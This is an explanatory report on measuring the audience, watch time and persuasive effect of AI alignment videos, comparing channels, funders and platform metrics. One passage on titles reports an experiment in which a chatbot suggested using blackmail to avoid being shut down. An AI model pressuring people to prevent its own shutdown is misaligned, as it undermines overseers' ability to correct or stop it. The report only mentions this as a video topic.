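# Measuring the reach, audience and persuasive effect of AI alignment videos

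## What these videos are and what can be measured

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. AI alignment videos are mainly about whether advanced AI will do this, and what happens if it does not. Many discuss existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The videos range from TikTok clips of under a minute to animated explainers and interviews lasting hours. YouTube creators have made them since the mid-2010s, and funding grew in 2025, when several nonprofits began paying for videos to reach the general public.

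The videos' message is disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that most experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, responds that top experts consider the risk of extinction a global priority. Viewing figures can't show whether a video is right or whether it changes minds, which are separate questions.

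### The channels

Eight channels recur in the published data. Robert Miles has presented videos on AI safety for about a decade, both on Computerphile, a computer science channel, and on his own channel. The studio Rational Animations makes animated explainers. AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd launched it in 2025, with Floyd as host. Its first video was a film of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development ends in human extinction or an extreme concentration of power. Drew Spartz runs Species, also known as AI Species, where he has moved from industry news towards stories of how superhuman AI could take over.

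Siliconversations is a channel of AI safety animations. The Inside View is Michaël Trazzi's channel of long interviews, with a TikTok account for clips. Liron Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a show of arguments and interviews about AI catastrophe. Cognitive Revolution is Nathan Labenz's interview podcast on AI in general. Labenz says it gets more engagement from audio listeners than from YouTube.

Any total for "AI alignment videos" depends on which channels are counted, and the category has no sharp boundary. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), the first public attempt to compare these channels on cost, includes Cognitive Revolution but leaves out Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster with a following among technology executives. Chen wanted to include Patel because of who listens to him. Abramovitch left him out because few of his episodes concern AI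 safety and because nobody named him when asked for AI safety YouTubers.

### Who pays

Large donors have paid for much of the animation. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,000,000 for Rational Animations after an earlier grant in 2021. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024), a grant record, lists another $1,495,355 over two years.

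The Future of Life Institute funds creators directly through its *Digital Media Accelerator*. Creators may propose anything from a series of explainers to a daily TikTok account, and they must disclose the support. The institute had funded 30 projects by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsors videos on channels that already have an audience. Its message can reach viewers through people who doubt it. For example, it sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel, SciShow, and Green told the Inquirer that he personally leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

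The Frame Fellowship trains and houses creators in San Francisco. According to its founder's account, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the first cohort had 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants for an eight-week program in early 2026. *Meet the Fellows* announced 14 more for the second cohort. Advertising and sponsorship also cover part of the cost of some channels, notably Species and Cognitive Revolution.

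### From spending to effect

A donor who funds a video hopes to set off a long series of events. The money produces a video, and a platform shows it to people (exposure). Some of them keep watching (attention), and some of those follow the argument (understanding). A few change their minds (belief), fewer still act on it (action), and their actions may or may not change the risk. A commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's post sketched a similar path from inputs to impact, and objected that the post's calculations stop at consumption, well before any change in the world.

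Outsiders have less evidence about the later stages. Grant records and creators' own statements provide evidence of spending, but they do not always agree. For example, Rational Animations reported a larger total than Abramovitch had reconstructed from public grants. Public view counts measure exposure. Attention is the best-measured stage because YouTube logs it continuously, but the logs are in each creator's private dashboard, so outsiders depend on creators to share them. Where creators did not send their figures, Abramovitch generally assumed that the average play covered 33% of the video.

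There is almost no data on whether viewers understand these videos. YouTube doesn't measure it, as a maker of interactive training videos pointed out under the same post. He suggested building questions into the videos, though he has an interest in that solution. Comments give some hint of what people took away, but only from the small minority who write them.

Evidence about belief comes from surveys and, less often, controlled experiments. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has surveyed people before and after they saw articles and videos about AI risk. The experiments compare people who saw a message with people who did not. Evidence about action comes from tracked links, course registrations and counts of emails to politicians.

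No one has measured the last link, the effect on risk, and even its direction is open to argument, because a video could persuade many people and still make good policy harder to pass. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that the money flowing to opposing AI camps had polarised the field and undermined policy responses.

In the *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* (2025), the channel's team wrote that they track views and watch hours but lack good data on who is watching or whether the videos change anyone's behavior. In reply to a reader from an animal charity evaluator, they said they had not yet settled on a final measure of success.

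A video can also have effects that would not show up in its own figures. One commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's post argued that a 45-second clip matters mainly because the viewer's feed then shows more videos on the subject. Chen said that a Doom Debates interview with Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin may be worth having because it puts his views on record, however few people watch it.

### How platforms count viewing

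A view is one play, not one person, and each platform counts plays under its own rules, which change. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a play in every format from its first frame (YouTube, 2026). A video that starts playing silently when someone rests a cursor on its thumbnail therefore gets a view, while a thumbnail that only appears on the screen gets an impression. YouTube kept its older, stricter count as "engaged views", which require a click or watching past the initial seconds. *Video play metrics* (2024), TikTok's glossary for advertisers, defines a video view as the video starting to play, which is as loose as YouTube's new rule.

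Totals from before and after the change are therefore not comparable. PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* (2026) found no sign that YouTube would restate old counts. YouTube also did not disclose the old thresholds for long videos, so nobody outside the company can correct for the change. YouTube had already made the switch for Shorts, its short vertical videos, in March 2025.

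According to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*, a video's public view count can include views from several kinds of paid placement, and a Shorts ad counts as a view as soon as it starts playing. YouTube excludes plays it judges to be low quality, such as the same video streaming in several tabs.

YouTube gives creators an estimate of unique viewers, which is meant to count a person once even if they watch on both a phone and a laptop. According to YouTube's *Understand your unique viewers data*, the estimate is available only for periods of up to 90 days, so a channel cannot look up how many individuals it has reached in five years. Views occasionally undercount people, as when three people watching one television produce a single view.

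Watch time is the total time that all viewers spent playing a video or channel, and a viewer-minute is one minute watched by one viewer. Average view duration is watch time divided by views, given in minutes or as a share of the video's length. The two versions can rank videos differently. For example, a ten-minute video with an average of 40% has a higher share than a forty-minute video with an average of 25%, but it was watched for four minutes on average rather than ten. YouTube still bases this average on engaged views, so an outsider who divides watch time by the public view count will get a lower figure than the creator sees.

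Retention is the share of viewers still watching at a given point. Creators see it as a curve that usually falls, with bumps where viewers went back to rewatch. It is the most detailed evidence of attention available, but it provides little evidence of understanding because, according to YouTube's *Measure key moments for audience retention*, a bump may mean that the passage drew viewers in or that it was unclear and they had to watch it again.

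CPM (cost per mille) is what advertisers pay per thousand views that include at least one ad. YouTube calls this "playback-based CPM" and uses "CPM" alone for the price of a thousand ads. In the example in YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics*, a video has 5,000 views, of which 1,000 carry one ad and 500 carry two, and the advertiser pays $7. That is $3.50 per thousand for the 2,000 ads, or $4.67 per thousand for the 1,500 views with ads, and neither figure counts the 3,500 views without ads.

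Spartz proposed CPM as a fairly objective sign of how much influence a creator has over an audience, but it is a rough one. The price varies with the season, the viewers' countries and the type of ad. Long videos also have room for more ads, and Spartz earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one. Abramovitch would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami, but most advertisers would choose the developer because they are looking for customers.

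A call to action is a request that viewers do something specific, such as email a representative or take a course. The action rate is the number of recorded actions divided by the number of views. Since August 2026, YouTube has counted more plays as views, so the rate can fall even if viewers' behavior doesn't change.

### What a video is for

Spartz also listed three ways a video can matter: introducing people to the subject, persuading them to act, and informing people who already work in the field. He thinks short clips do relatively well at introductions and worse at the other two. This matters for measurement because a video that succeeds at one of these can look like a failure when judged on another.

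If a video aims to introduce people to AI alignment, the relevant measure is how many viewers first learned about the subject from it. Repeat viewing by fans adds watch time but does almost nothing for that aim. YouTube separates new viewers from returning ones, but "new" means new to the channel during the chosen period, so it can include people who have read about AI risk for years. Only asking viewers can show whether the idea was new to them.

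If a video aims to make people act, the relevant measure is its counterfactual effect, the number of actions people took that they would not otherwise have taken. Reach is a poor substitute. After talking to ControlAI, Trazzi reported that Siliconversations' videos about emailing representatives led to many more emails than ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations, a far bigger channel. He attributed the difference to Siliconversations having built a whole video around the request. AI in Context wanted its viewers to do something but had not decided what.

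A video for people in the field might succeed by reaching the right few hundred people. View counts are nearly useless for judging such a video, and the sensible method is to ask researchers and policy staff what they watch and whether it affected their work.

### An invented example

Suppose a donor spends $100,000 on a 20-minute video that ends by asking viewers to email their representative, and its public view count reaches a million. All figures in this example are made up.

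| Stage | Number | Who could know |
|---|---|---|
| Public views | 1,000,000 | Anyone |
| Engaged views | 800,000 | The creator |
| Individual viewers | 600,000 | The creator, as an estimate |
| Viewers who reach the main argument at minute eight | 150,000 | The creator, roughly, from the retention curve |
| Viewers who could restate the argument the next day | 60,000 | Nobody, without a test |
| Viewers who changed their minds because of the video | 12,000 | Nobody, without a survey and a comparison group |
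| Viewers who send one email each | 1,000 | The campaign, if it tracks them |
| Viewers who would not have emailed otherwise | 700 | Nobody, without a comparison group |

If the average engaged view lasts five minutes, watch time totals four million viewer-minutes, or about 67,000 hours. The donor has paid 10 cents per view, $100 per email and about $143 per email that the video caused. The action rate is 0.1% of public views, or 0.125% of engaged ones. These figures all describe the same video, and a fundraising page could truthfully lead with any of them.

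People counted in one row of the table may also be missing from earlier rows. Most of the 1,000 people who sent an email may have been worried about AI before they watched the video, in which case few of them would be among the 12,000 who changed their minds. And if 300 of the 600,000 viewers work on AI policy and learned something they later used, that could be the video's most valuable effect, but the table has no row for it.

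## Public view and subscriber counts

Public view and subscriber counts are the easiest figures to find for AI alignment videos, but they go out of date quickly. Many published totals come from third-party sites that collect public data and add their own estimates. For example, OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* (2026) combines view counts, which are useful leads, with AI-generated guesses about the age and interests of the studio's viewers, which are worth little. *Subscriber count graphs of popular youtubers on ASI risk* (2026), a LessWrong forum post on channels that discuss artificial superintelligence (ASI), relied on a similar site, ViewStats. Totals from the people who run a channel are more reliable, such as those 80,000 Hours has published for AI in Context.

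A commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's post listed each channel's views per dollar. Multiplying these figures by the costs Abramovitch used gives estimates of about 7 million views for Robert Miles's own channel and 5 million for The Inside View's TikTok account. The same calculation gives 17.5 million for the Future of Life Institute's channel, close to the 17 million Trazzi reported.

All the figures in this table predate YouTube's looser counting rule of 24 August 2026.

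| Channel | Date | Subscribers | Views | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations | 17 August 2026 | 470,000 | 34.2 million | OutlierKit |
| Species | April 2026 | Over 300,000 | 10 million for one video | The Philadelphia Inquirer, the views from Spartz |
| AI in Context | March 2026 | About 247,000 gained from two videos by December 2025 | Over 13 million for the same two videos | 80,000 Hours |
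| Lethal Intelligence | 19 March 2026 | 162,000 | – | *Subscriber count graphs of popular youtubers on ASI risk* |
| Future of Life Institute | September 2025 | – | 17 million | Trazzi, under Abramovitch and Chen's post |
| Robert Miles (own channel) | September 2025 | – | About 7 million | Calculated from the same comments |
| The Inside View (TikTok) | September 2025 | – | About 5 million | Calculated from the same comments |
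| ControlAI (own channel) | April 2026 | – | Just over 8,000 since the start of 2025 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

A channel's total view count can be a poor guide to how often people watched its AI alignment videos. Rational Animations' most popular video shows Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die. It has 5.5 million views, 16% of the channel's total. OutlierKit sorted 48 of the channel's recent videos by topic and put only 16 under AI safety and alignment.

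The Future of Life Institute's total is even less informative. Abramovitch had entered 17 million views for the institute's podcast, but Trazzi pointed out that this figure covered the whole channel. Three videos about killer drones and nuclear war had about 12 million of those views, and the podcast had about 1 million.

Subscriber counts are a poor guide to how many people will watch a channel's next video. AI in Context had published only a trailer before its first full video, which reached millions of people who had never subscribed. The channel gained roughly one subscriber for every 45 views. Rational Animations has far more subscribers, yet its typical recent video gets about 244,000 views. According to the LessWrong post, the rate of growth matters more than the total because YouTube channels grow exponentially. AI in Context's growth looks more like two jumps, of about 197,000 subscribers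 from the first video and 50,000 from the second.

### How uneven the reach is

The AI in Context team expected its first video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million, 178 times the upper estimate, and by March 2026 it had passed 10 million.

Before the second video came out, a member of the team warned that people should expect "a lot of regression to the mean". The video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, had 2.7 million views by December and over 3 million by March. That was less than a third of the first video's count but far more than the team had originally hoped for. The first video's three-month head start accounted for part of the gap in December, though 80,000 Hours reported that views of both had largely tailed off by then. On most days after the second video's launch, more people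 still watched the first.

The third video, about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in March 2026. 80,000 Hours announced it on release, before it had accumulated any views.

When view counts vary this much, an average may not be close to any actual video's count. The first two AI in Context videos averaged 5.8 million views in December, but neither had a count near that figure. A commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's post suggested a Bayesian adjustment that would give a channel's average less weight when the channel has made only a few videos. Robert Miles has made dozens, so the views on his next video are much easier to predict. Shapira would instead give Doom Debates credit for the chance that it keeps growing exponentially. Abramovitch counted only past views because he expected every creator to be able to argue that their own channel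 would grow.

### Titles, thumbnails and topics

Drew Spartz gave an example of a title's effect on views at a Frame Fellowship event in Berkeley. He had made a video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and the video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Spartz said the video went on to get 10 million views. The video is probably "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown", which Social Discovery's *Species*, a directory entry for the channel, dates to 1 October 2025.

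Spartz's account compares a single video before and after its title changed. Some videos start slowly and take off once YouTube finds people who like them, whatever the title. For instance, the click-through rate (the share of people shown the thumbnail who click on it) of AI in Context's first video rose as viewers from YouTube's recommendations replaced the newsletter readers who had made up much of the early audience. The new title may well have been the main cause of Spartz's 10 million views, but his account can't establish how many he would have got without it.

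Tests that show different thumbnails to different viewers over the same period are better evidence. AI in Context makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, most of them after launch, and uses YouTube's testing tool to compare them. It made at least two of its three winning thumbnails after the videos came out. The team usually changes titles and thumbnails at different times to separate their effects. 80,000 Hours found that test results can shift noticeably between the third and sixth hours and usually settle after about six.

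The team has found few general rules for thumbnails. Large text works well and graphs do surprisingly well, while the host's face helps only sometimes. The team tried once to pick a thumbnail before launch using paid ads, but the ads did not predict the later results. It also stops some tests early when a thumbnail is clearly doing badly, which saves views but makes the winner more likely to be due to chance. The tests only rank thumbnails against each other. The team calls constant testing crucial, but nobody knows how many views the first video would have had with its original thumbnail.

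The choice of topic may matter more than either. Several creators with different presenters, budgets and styles had hits with the *AI 2027* scenario, so the topic is a plausible common cause. The BBC World Service's video about it did unusually well for that channel, and the physics YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan's did 8.1 times as well as her average. Spartz also had a multi-million-view video on the scenario, according to *What's going on in video in AI safety these days?*, a list of people working in the area. But these examples are all successes, and nobody has counted the *AI 2027* videos that failed.

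The MechaHitler video got far fewer views than the first video despite a higher click-through rate, so its title and thumbnail can't fully explain the difference. 80,000 Hours thinks people were less inclined to share it. Only 1.1% of its traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 4% for the first video. Most viewers of either video probably found it through YouTube itself.

### Borrowed audiences

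ControlAI has published videos on its own channel and paid creators who already had viewers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the channel's videos got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views and the SciShow episode ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million, each roughly 200 times the channel's total.

Sponsorship also reaches people who were not looking for the subject, which helps if the aim is to introduce it. The potential audiences are large. AI safety groups have approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, over 40 times as many as Rational Animations.

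A view of a sponsored video does not always mean the same amount of exposure to the sponsor's message. Many sponsors buy a short ad in the middle of an unrelated video, and viewers can skip it. The blog fromjason.xyz objected that ControlAI had financed the whole of SciShow's video *We've Lost Control of AI*, which Hank Green ended by recommending ControlAI to his audience. This arrangement implies that most of the video's 1.8 million views included at least some of the argument, whereas the same count would indicate much less exposure if ControlAI had bought only an ad.

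Recommendations seem to be a weaker way of reaching another creator's audience. Green urged his own channel's followers to watch the MechaHitler video, but 80,000 Hours could see no clear effect on its views. Many commenters said they had subscribed because of him, although the graph of new subscribers showed no obvious bump.

### AI alignment videos among all AI videos

Ten million views is a lot for one video, but small next to the total for videos about AI. *Memes > Doom*, a June 2026 analysis from the Substack newsletter Free Systems, tried to measure that total. It covered about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos posted in 2026, which together had more than 2 billion views.

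Free Systems found the videos by searching for keywords related to positive or negative feelings about AI, and transcribed them with speech recognition software. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, used the transcripts to filter out irrelevant videos and judge whether each of the rest embraced or opposed AI. They then rechecked those judgments under stricter rules and assigned topics from a fixed list. People checked samples by hand to set the thresholds. When tallying topics, Free Systems weighted each video by its view count.

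Videos by "adopters" outnumbered videos by "resisters" by about 3 to 1. Memes and visual effects made up 43% of the adopters' reach, and advice on careers and productivity made up another 25%. Among resisters, the largest topic was the theft of creative work, at 22%, followed by deepfakes and misinformation at 19%, job losses and general hatred of AI at 13% each, existential risk at 8%, and energy and data centers at 6%.

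The 8% is a share of the resisters' reach only. If the 3-to-1 ratio also holds for views, and nearly all of the 2 billion views belong to one camp or the other, existential risk videos had roughly 40 million views, or 2% of the total. Some of these videos were not about AI alignment in the sense used here. Free Systems' examples include a TikTok warning that AI "can be very demonic". Many of the most popular were clips of famous figures, or summaries of what they said, such as Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to speak about AI's dangers.

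One more video with 10 million views would raise the figure of about 40 million by a quarter, and the sample excludes the two biggest hits in the table above because both date from 2025. A search for words that express liking or disliking AI may also miss a calm explanation of why AI could be dangerous, or a video with a title like the one Species used in April 2026, "Something Strange Is Happening."

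One reader of the study pointed out that it classified creators' attitudes, so a video with 2 million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" counts as adoption. Another doubted that a meme made with AI shows anything about what people think of AI. Both are good reasons to distrust the 3-to-1 ratio as a measure of public opinion, but they matter less for estimating how much of the resisters' reach concerned existential risk.

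Another objection to the 8% figure is that a list of risk-focused channels has a combined 271 million views, nearly seven times the estimate of 40 million. But the list counts all videos on those channels from all years, including Rational Animations' Game of Life video, while Free Systems counted individual videos from 2026. Both numbers can therefore be right. The keyword search may still have missed some of those channels' 2026 videos, and looking for them in the sample would show whether it did.

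The list's author is uncertain but may be Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of AI doom warnings who writes the newsletter AI Panic. Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a directory entry for the newsletter, shows a 2026 article in which she reviewed ten studies of AI in the media and criticised them for overlooking organised creators and influencers, a criticism the list supports.

The share may also have risen since June. Fortune (2026) reported that a post on X by Jacob Coxon about AI catastrophe passed 100 million views within days in September 2026. A similar post by Jan Leike, when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million. These are views of text on another platform, where a post only has to appear on someone's screen to count as viewed, so they can't be added to video totals. But they suggest an estimate from the first half of 2026 could already be too low.

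A larger project could eventually settle the question about earlier years. Tina Law, a sociologist at the University of California, Davis, is building a database of more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI from 2019 to 2025. According to UC Davis, she wants to know what information about AI is available on YouTube, whom people treat as experts, how those experts explain AI, and how viewers interact with them. Her team is labelling a small sample by hand so that AI models can classify the rest from the frames, transcripts and comments. So far Law has described only the kinds of videos, which include explainers, business tips, videos by companies such as Google, and entirely AI-generated videos. She has not yet published a figure for videos about existential risk.

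### What the counts hide

Some views are repeats, so a video's view count can be higher than the number of people who watched it. When Green recommended the MechaHitler video, he told people to "watch it a second time" so that YouTube would show it to more people.

The same people also tend to watch several videos on a channel. One commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's post suggested counting a channel's usual views as regulars and any views above that as new people. If a channel that routinely gets 10,000 views has a video with 100,000, the rule counts 90,000 of them as new. By that rule, Rational Animations' recent video *Do they know that we know that they know?*, with 659,000 views, reached about 415,000 people beyond its regular audience. The rule is crude, because regulars can skip a video and newcomers can watch twice, but it is better than counting every view as a new person.

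Adding channels together makes the problem worse, because anyone who subscribes to two of them is counted twice. OutlierKit lists AI in Context among the channels whose audiences resemble that of Rational Animations, so some people may subscribe to both. YouTube estimates unique viewers for only one channel at a time, so even the creators don't know how much their audiences overlap. The 271 million views on the disputed list could come from a very large audience or from a much smaller group of enthusiasts.

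Some creators also pay YouTube to show their videos as advertisements. ControlAI's sponsorships instead pay the creator, and viewers find the video in the usual way. Trazzi wrote that advertising had inflated the views of a couple of the podcasts in Abramovitch and Chen's comparison, and suggested checking the ratio of likes to views. A podcast with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a ratio of 0.25%, which he considered 20 to 40 times too low for a video without paid promotion.

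That implies a normal ratio of 5% to 10%, which is probably too high. AI in Context's first video had likes equal to about 4% of its views and its second just under 6%, and both were unusually popular. But 0.25% is about a sixteenth of the lower figure, so Trazzi's test would still flag his example. The test is less reliable for ratios of 1% or 2%, which might occur only because viewers watched on a television or didn't much like the video.

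Abramovitch saw nothing wrong with paid promotion, since a channel's costs include what it spends on ads. He named Cognitive Revolution as a show that advertises its videos. Chen agreed, provided the ads reach equally suitable people. Another commenter would be "pretty shocked" if ads reached equally suitable people, because those people had not chosen to watch.

The public view count combines paid and unpaid views, and outsiders have little besides the like ratio to tell them apart. That ratio is now harder to interpret because YouTube's looser counting rule lowers it for every channel, including those that have never bought an ad.

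## Creators' own data on watch time, retention and audience

YouTube and TikTok show creators how long people watched their videos, along with estimates of viewers' ages and locations. A few makers of AI alignment videos have published some of these figures, mostly in the second half of 2025. The figures are better evidence of attention than public view counts, but each creator chose what to share, and outsiders can only check whether the numbers are consistent with each other.

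The figures all predate August 2026, when YouTube loosened its rule for counting views. Creators' view counts rose after the change, according to Doyle and Cohen's *YouTube Views Skyrocket*.

### AI in Context

*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) reported that the channel's first video had about 1.4 million watch hours by December 2025 and its second had 419,000. 80,000 Hours (2025), the organisation behind the channel, estimated that people spent 578,733 hours on all of its content in 2024. The first video drew about 2.4 times that many hours in under six months.

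The average view covered 29% of the first video and 35% of the second. Messinger saw the higher share as a point in the second video's favour. A commenter on her post calculated that these shares equalled about 10 and 13.5 minutes per view, and thought both results were really impressive.

The 10-minute figure is about right. The first video's 1.4 million hours of watch time come to 9.4 minutes for each of its 8.9 million views, and 29% of its 34-minute length is 9.9 minutes. Rounding could account for the difference.

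The 13.5 minutes doesn't match the second video's total watch time, since 419,000 hours over 2.7 million views is 9.3 minutes per view. The video is at least about 39 minutes long. In *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi*, Messinger and Floyd (2025) said they wanted to test a length of 35 to 40 minutes, and an AI-generated summary, Summyt's *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one*, puts the start of the last chapter at 38:50. An average of 35% would therefore be almost 14 minutes per view, or over 600,000 hours in total.

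Dividing total watch time by views normally gives a figure close to YouTube's own average view duration. For example, Zucker's *How Gianmarco Soresi Got 1 Million Views On His YouTube Special* reports 383,600 watch hours and 995,307 views for a stand-up comedy show. That is 23.1 minutes per view, and YouTube's own average was 23 minutes and 16 seconds.

One possible explanation is that the 35% and the totals cover different periods. Google defines average view duration as an estimate for the selected video and date range, so the average for a video's first few weeks can differ from its lifetime average. Early viewers probably included more of the channel's fans, who may have watched for longer. The figures could also contain a mistake, since Messinger warned that she had used language models to draft parts of the post and that some errors might remain.

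The comparison between the two videos depends on which figure is wrong. If the totals are right, people watched the second video for about as long as the first but saw a smaller share of it (24%, compared with 28% of the first).

Average watch time is also a poor guide to how many people reached the end. An average of nine minutes could mean that almost everyone left after nine minutes, or that a quarter of viewers watched the whole video while the rest left at once. The retention curve would show which happened, but the team has published only the averages.

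The average does limit how many views could have reached the call to action. According to Summyt, the second video starts telling viewers how they can help at 37:42. If the mean is 9.3 minutes, at most about 25% of views (9.3 divided by 37.7) can have lasted that long, because a larger share would by itself push the mean above 9.3 (Markov's inequality). So unless people skipped ahead, at least three-quarters of the views ended before the call to action. The true proportion is probably much higher, since the share lasting that long could reach 25% only if everyone else watched nothing at all.

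The first video gained about 22 subscribers per thousand views, and the second about 19. Messinger's own ratios are slightly lower, at 21 and 17. The second video may have been a little less persuasive, but it was also at a disadvantage because people who had subscribed after the first couldn't do so again.

### Robert Miles and Computerphile

Robert Miles wrote in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's post that his own channel had 773,130 hours of watch time by September 2025. AI in Context's first video got 1.8 times as much in a few months.

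Miles's total is 46.4 million viewer-minutes, compared with the 31.6 million Abramovitch estimated from public data by assuming people watched 33% of each video. If Abramovitch's script used the correct view counts and video lengths, Miles's viewers watched about 48% on average. The channel's view count is known only roughly, but if it is about 7 million, the average view lasted between six and seven minutes.

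Most of Miles's watch time probably comes from Computerphile, a channel he doesn't own. He listed his videos there, left out some that weren't really about AI, and used a modified version of Abramovitch's script to estimate the viewer-minutes for the rest. The estimate was 97 million, about twice the total for his own channel. Without his earliest videos, which he made before he had funding, it was 75 million.

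These Computerphile figures are weaker evidence than the 773,130 hours, because they rest on the same 33% assumption that underestimated watch time on Miles's own channel. If Computerphile's viewers watch as large a share of each video as Miles's do, the real figure, which Computerphile could look up, is closer to 140 million.

### Why the percentage falls with length

Creators usually quote the average percentage of a video that people watched, but this depends heavily on the video's length. Trazzi wrote that a good 12-minute video of his, with 40,000 views, averaged about 40%, while his most viewed podcasts averaged 12%. Spartz put the average for Species at 30% to 35%, after Abramovitch had guessed 50%.

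The average viewer may have spent longer watching Trazzi's podcasts than the short video, despite watching a smaller percentage of them. Forty percent of the 12-minute video is 4.8 minutes. Twelve percent of a podcast is more than that if the podcast lasts over 40 minutes, and for a two-hour interview it is 14.4 minutes.

The cause is partly arithmetic. The average time watched is the area under the retention curve, and the average share is that area divided by the video's length. Another hour of video adds a full hour to the length, but it adds viewing time only from the people who are still there. Suppose that a tenth of the remaining viewers leave every minute, however long the video is:

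| Length of video | Average time watched | Average share watched |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 6.8 minutes | 57% |
| 40 minutes | 9.4 minutes | 23% |
| 2 hours | 9.5 minutes | 8% |

The three videos are equally good at keeping people, yet the longest has about a seventh of the shortest one's percentage. Real viewers don't leave at a constant rate. Many leave in the first few seconds, and someone who clicks on a two-hour interview may have set aside time to watch it.

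General benchmarks tend not to account for this. Messinger's retrospective included benchmarks from the chatbot Claude, which rated an average of 40% to 50% as solid for long videos, 50% to 60% as strong, and anything higher as excellent. Both AI in Context videos fall short of "solid", though Messinger thought the thresholds were far too high.

She was probably right. Viewers watched an average of 35.1% of Soresi's 66-minute comedy show, so it would fall short too, even though the average view lasted 23 minutes. A ten-minute video that people watched for an average of four and a half minutes would pass.

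Similar videos from the same organisation make a better comparison. Viewers watched an average of 23.3% and 34.8%, respectively, of 80,000 Hours' earlier main-channel videos on the risks from AI and biotechnology. AI in Context's figures are in the same range, and its first video reached a far larger audience than a careers organisation would normally attract. YouTube often builds an audience that large by recommending a video to people with less and less obvious interest in it, which can lower the average share watched even as total watch time grows.

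Minutes watched are a fairer way to compare videos of different lengths, but they don't show whether people paid attention either. In a comment on Messinger and Floyd's announcement of the second video, one reader asked for a podcast version so they could listen while doing other things. Playing the YouTube video in the background counts towards its watch time in the same way as following every step of the argument.

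According to YouTube, creators can also compare retention between subscribers and non-subscribers, and between new and returning viewers. Those curves would show whether people new to the channel keep watching through the argument or whether existing fans account for most of the watch time. The creators who have shared data gave averages across all their viewers.

### Short clips

Watch time is harder to collect on TikTok. Trazzi had to add it up by hand on a computer, and counted 4.15 million viewer-minutes for The Inside View's account between 15 June and 10 September 2025. Over about 5 million views, that averages roughly 50 seconds per view, compared with more than nine minutes for AI in Context.

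Trazzi's most viewed clip had 1.4 million views. According to TikTok's analytics, 15.5% of viewers, or about 217,000, watched all of it, and the clip brought in 11,000 new followers. Trazzi assumed that all the new followers had finished the clip, which would mean that about 5% of those who finished it followed him.

But he also reported that 18% of the clip's viewers were still watching at the halfway point and 10% at the end. The last figure should be at least 15.5% if that share of viewers saw the whole clip. TikTok may count people as having finished slightly before the last frame, or treat repeat plays differently in the two measures. If the 10% figure is right, 140,000 people finished the clip rather than 217,000.

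A commenter suspected that most TikTok viewers scroll idly and never properly engage with a clip. Trazzi replied that most people who watch the first half stay until the end. The completion figure implies that 86% of them stayed and the retention figure implies 56%, so the claim holds on both, but only narrowly on the second.

He also pointed out that the account's watch time came mainly from longer clips. Six of his ten most viewed clips ran for more than a minute, and four of those ran for more than two, while clips of 10 to 20 seconds got few views. This is reasonable evidence that some people stop scrolling and listen, but it can't show how many understood what they heard.

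The clip's effect on followers seems clearer. It showed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicting what AI would do over the next one or two years. According to Trazzi's updates to *Grow an AI Safety Tiktok Channel* on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, his account grew from 2,000 to 14,400 followers in two weeks of August 2025. The Schmidt clip had 1.2 million of the project's 2.6 million views at the time, so it probably supplied most of the followers he had then.

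Those people may not have been looking for videos about alignment. Schmidt talked about automation, AI agents, and self-improving AI. Trazzi deliberately mixes clips about safety with others whose message is only that AI matters. He hopes followers will move from one kind to the other, but he has not published data on whether they do. The clip gained one follower for every 127 views, a much lower rate than AI in Context's one for every 45, although following on TikTok and subscribing on YouTube are not quite the same decision.

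### Who watches

Trazzi has also published the most detailed audience data. A third of his TikTok viewers were in the United States, and more than half were in the US, Britain, Australia or other rich countries. Of his TikTok viewers, 88% were over 25 and 61% were over 35.

Only 12% of his viewers were 25 or younger, though he had told donors he wanted to reach young people. In his Manifund proposal, written about a month earlier, he argued that long YouTube videos were missing "younger generations who get information from TikTok", and gave as an example a student who had left MIT to work at an AI safety nonprofit.

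When Abramovitch gave the TikTok audience a low rating, Trazzi defended it with the same figures and described his viewers as mostly older people with high incomes. The data he listed covers age and country, but not income. A viewer in the United States is probably richer than the average person in the world, but not necessarily rich for an American or more likely to work on AI.

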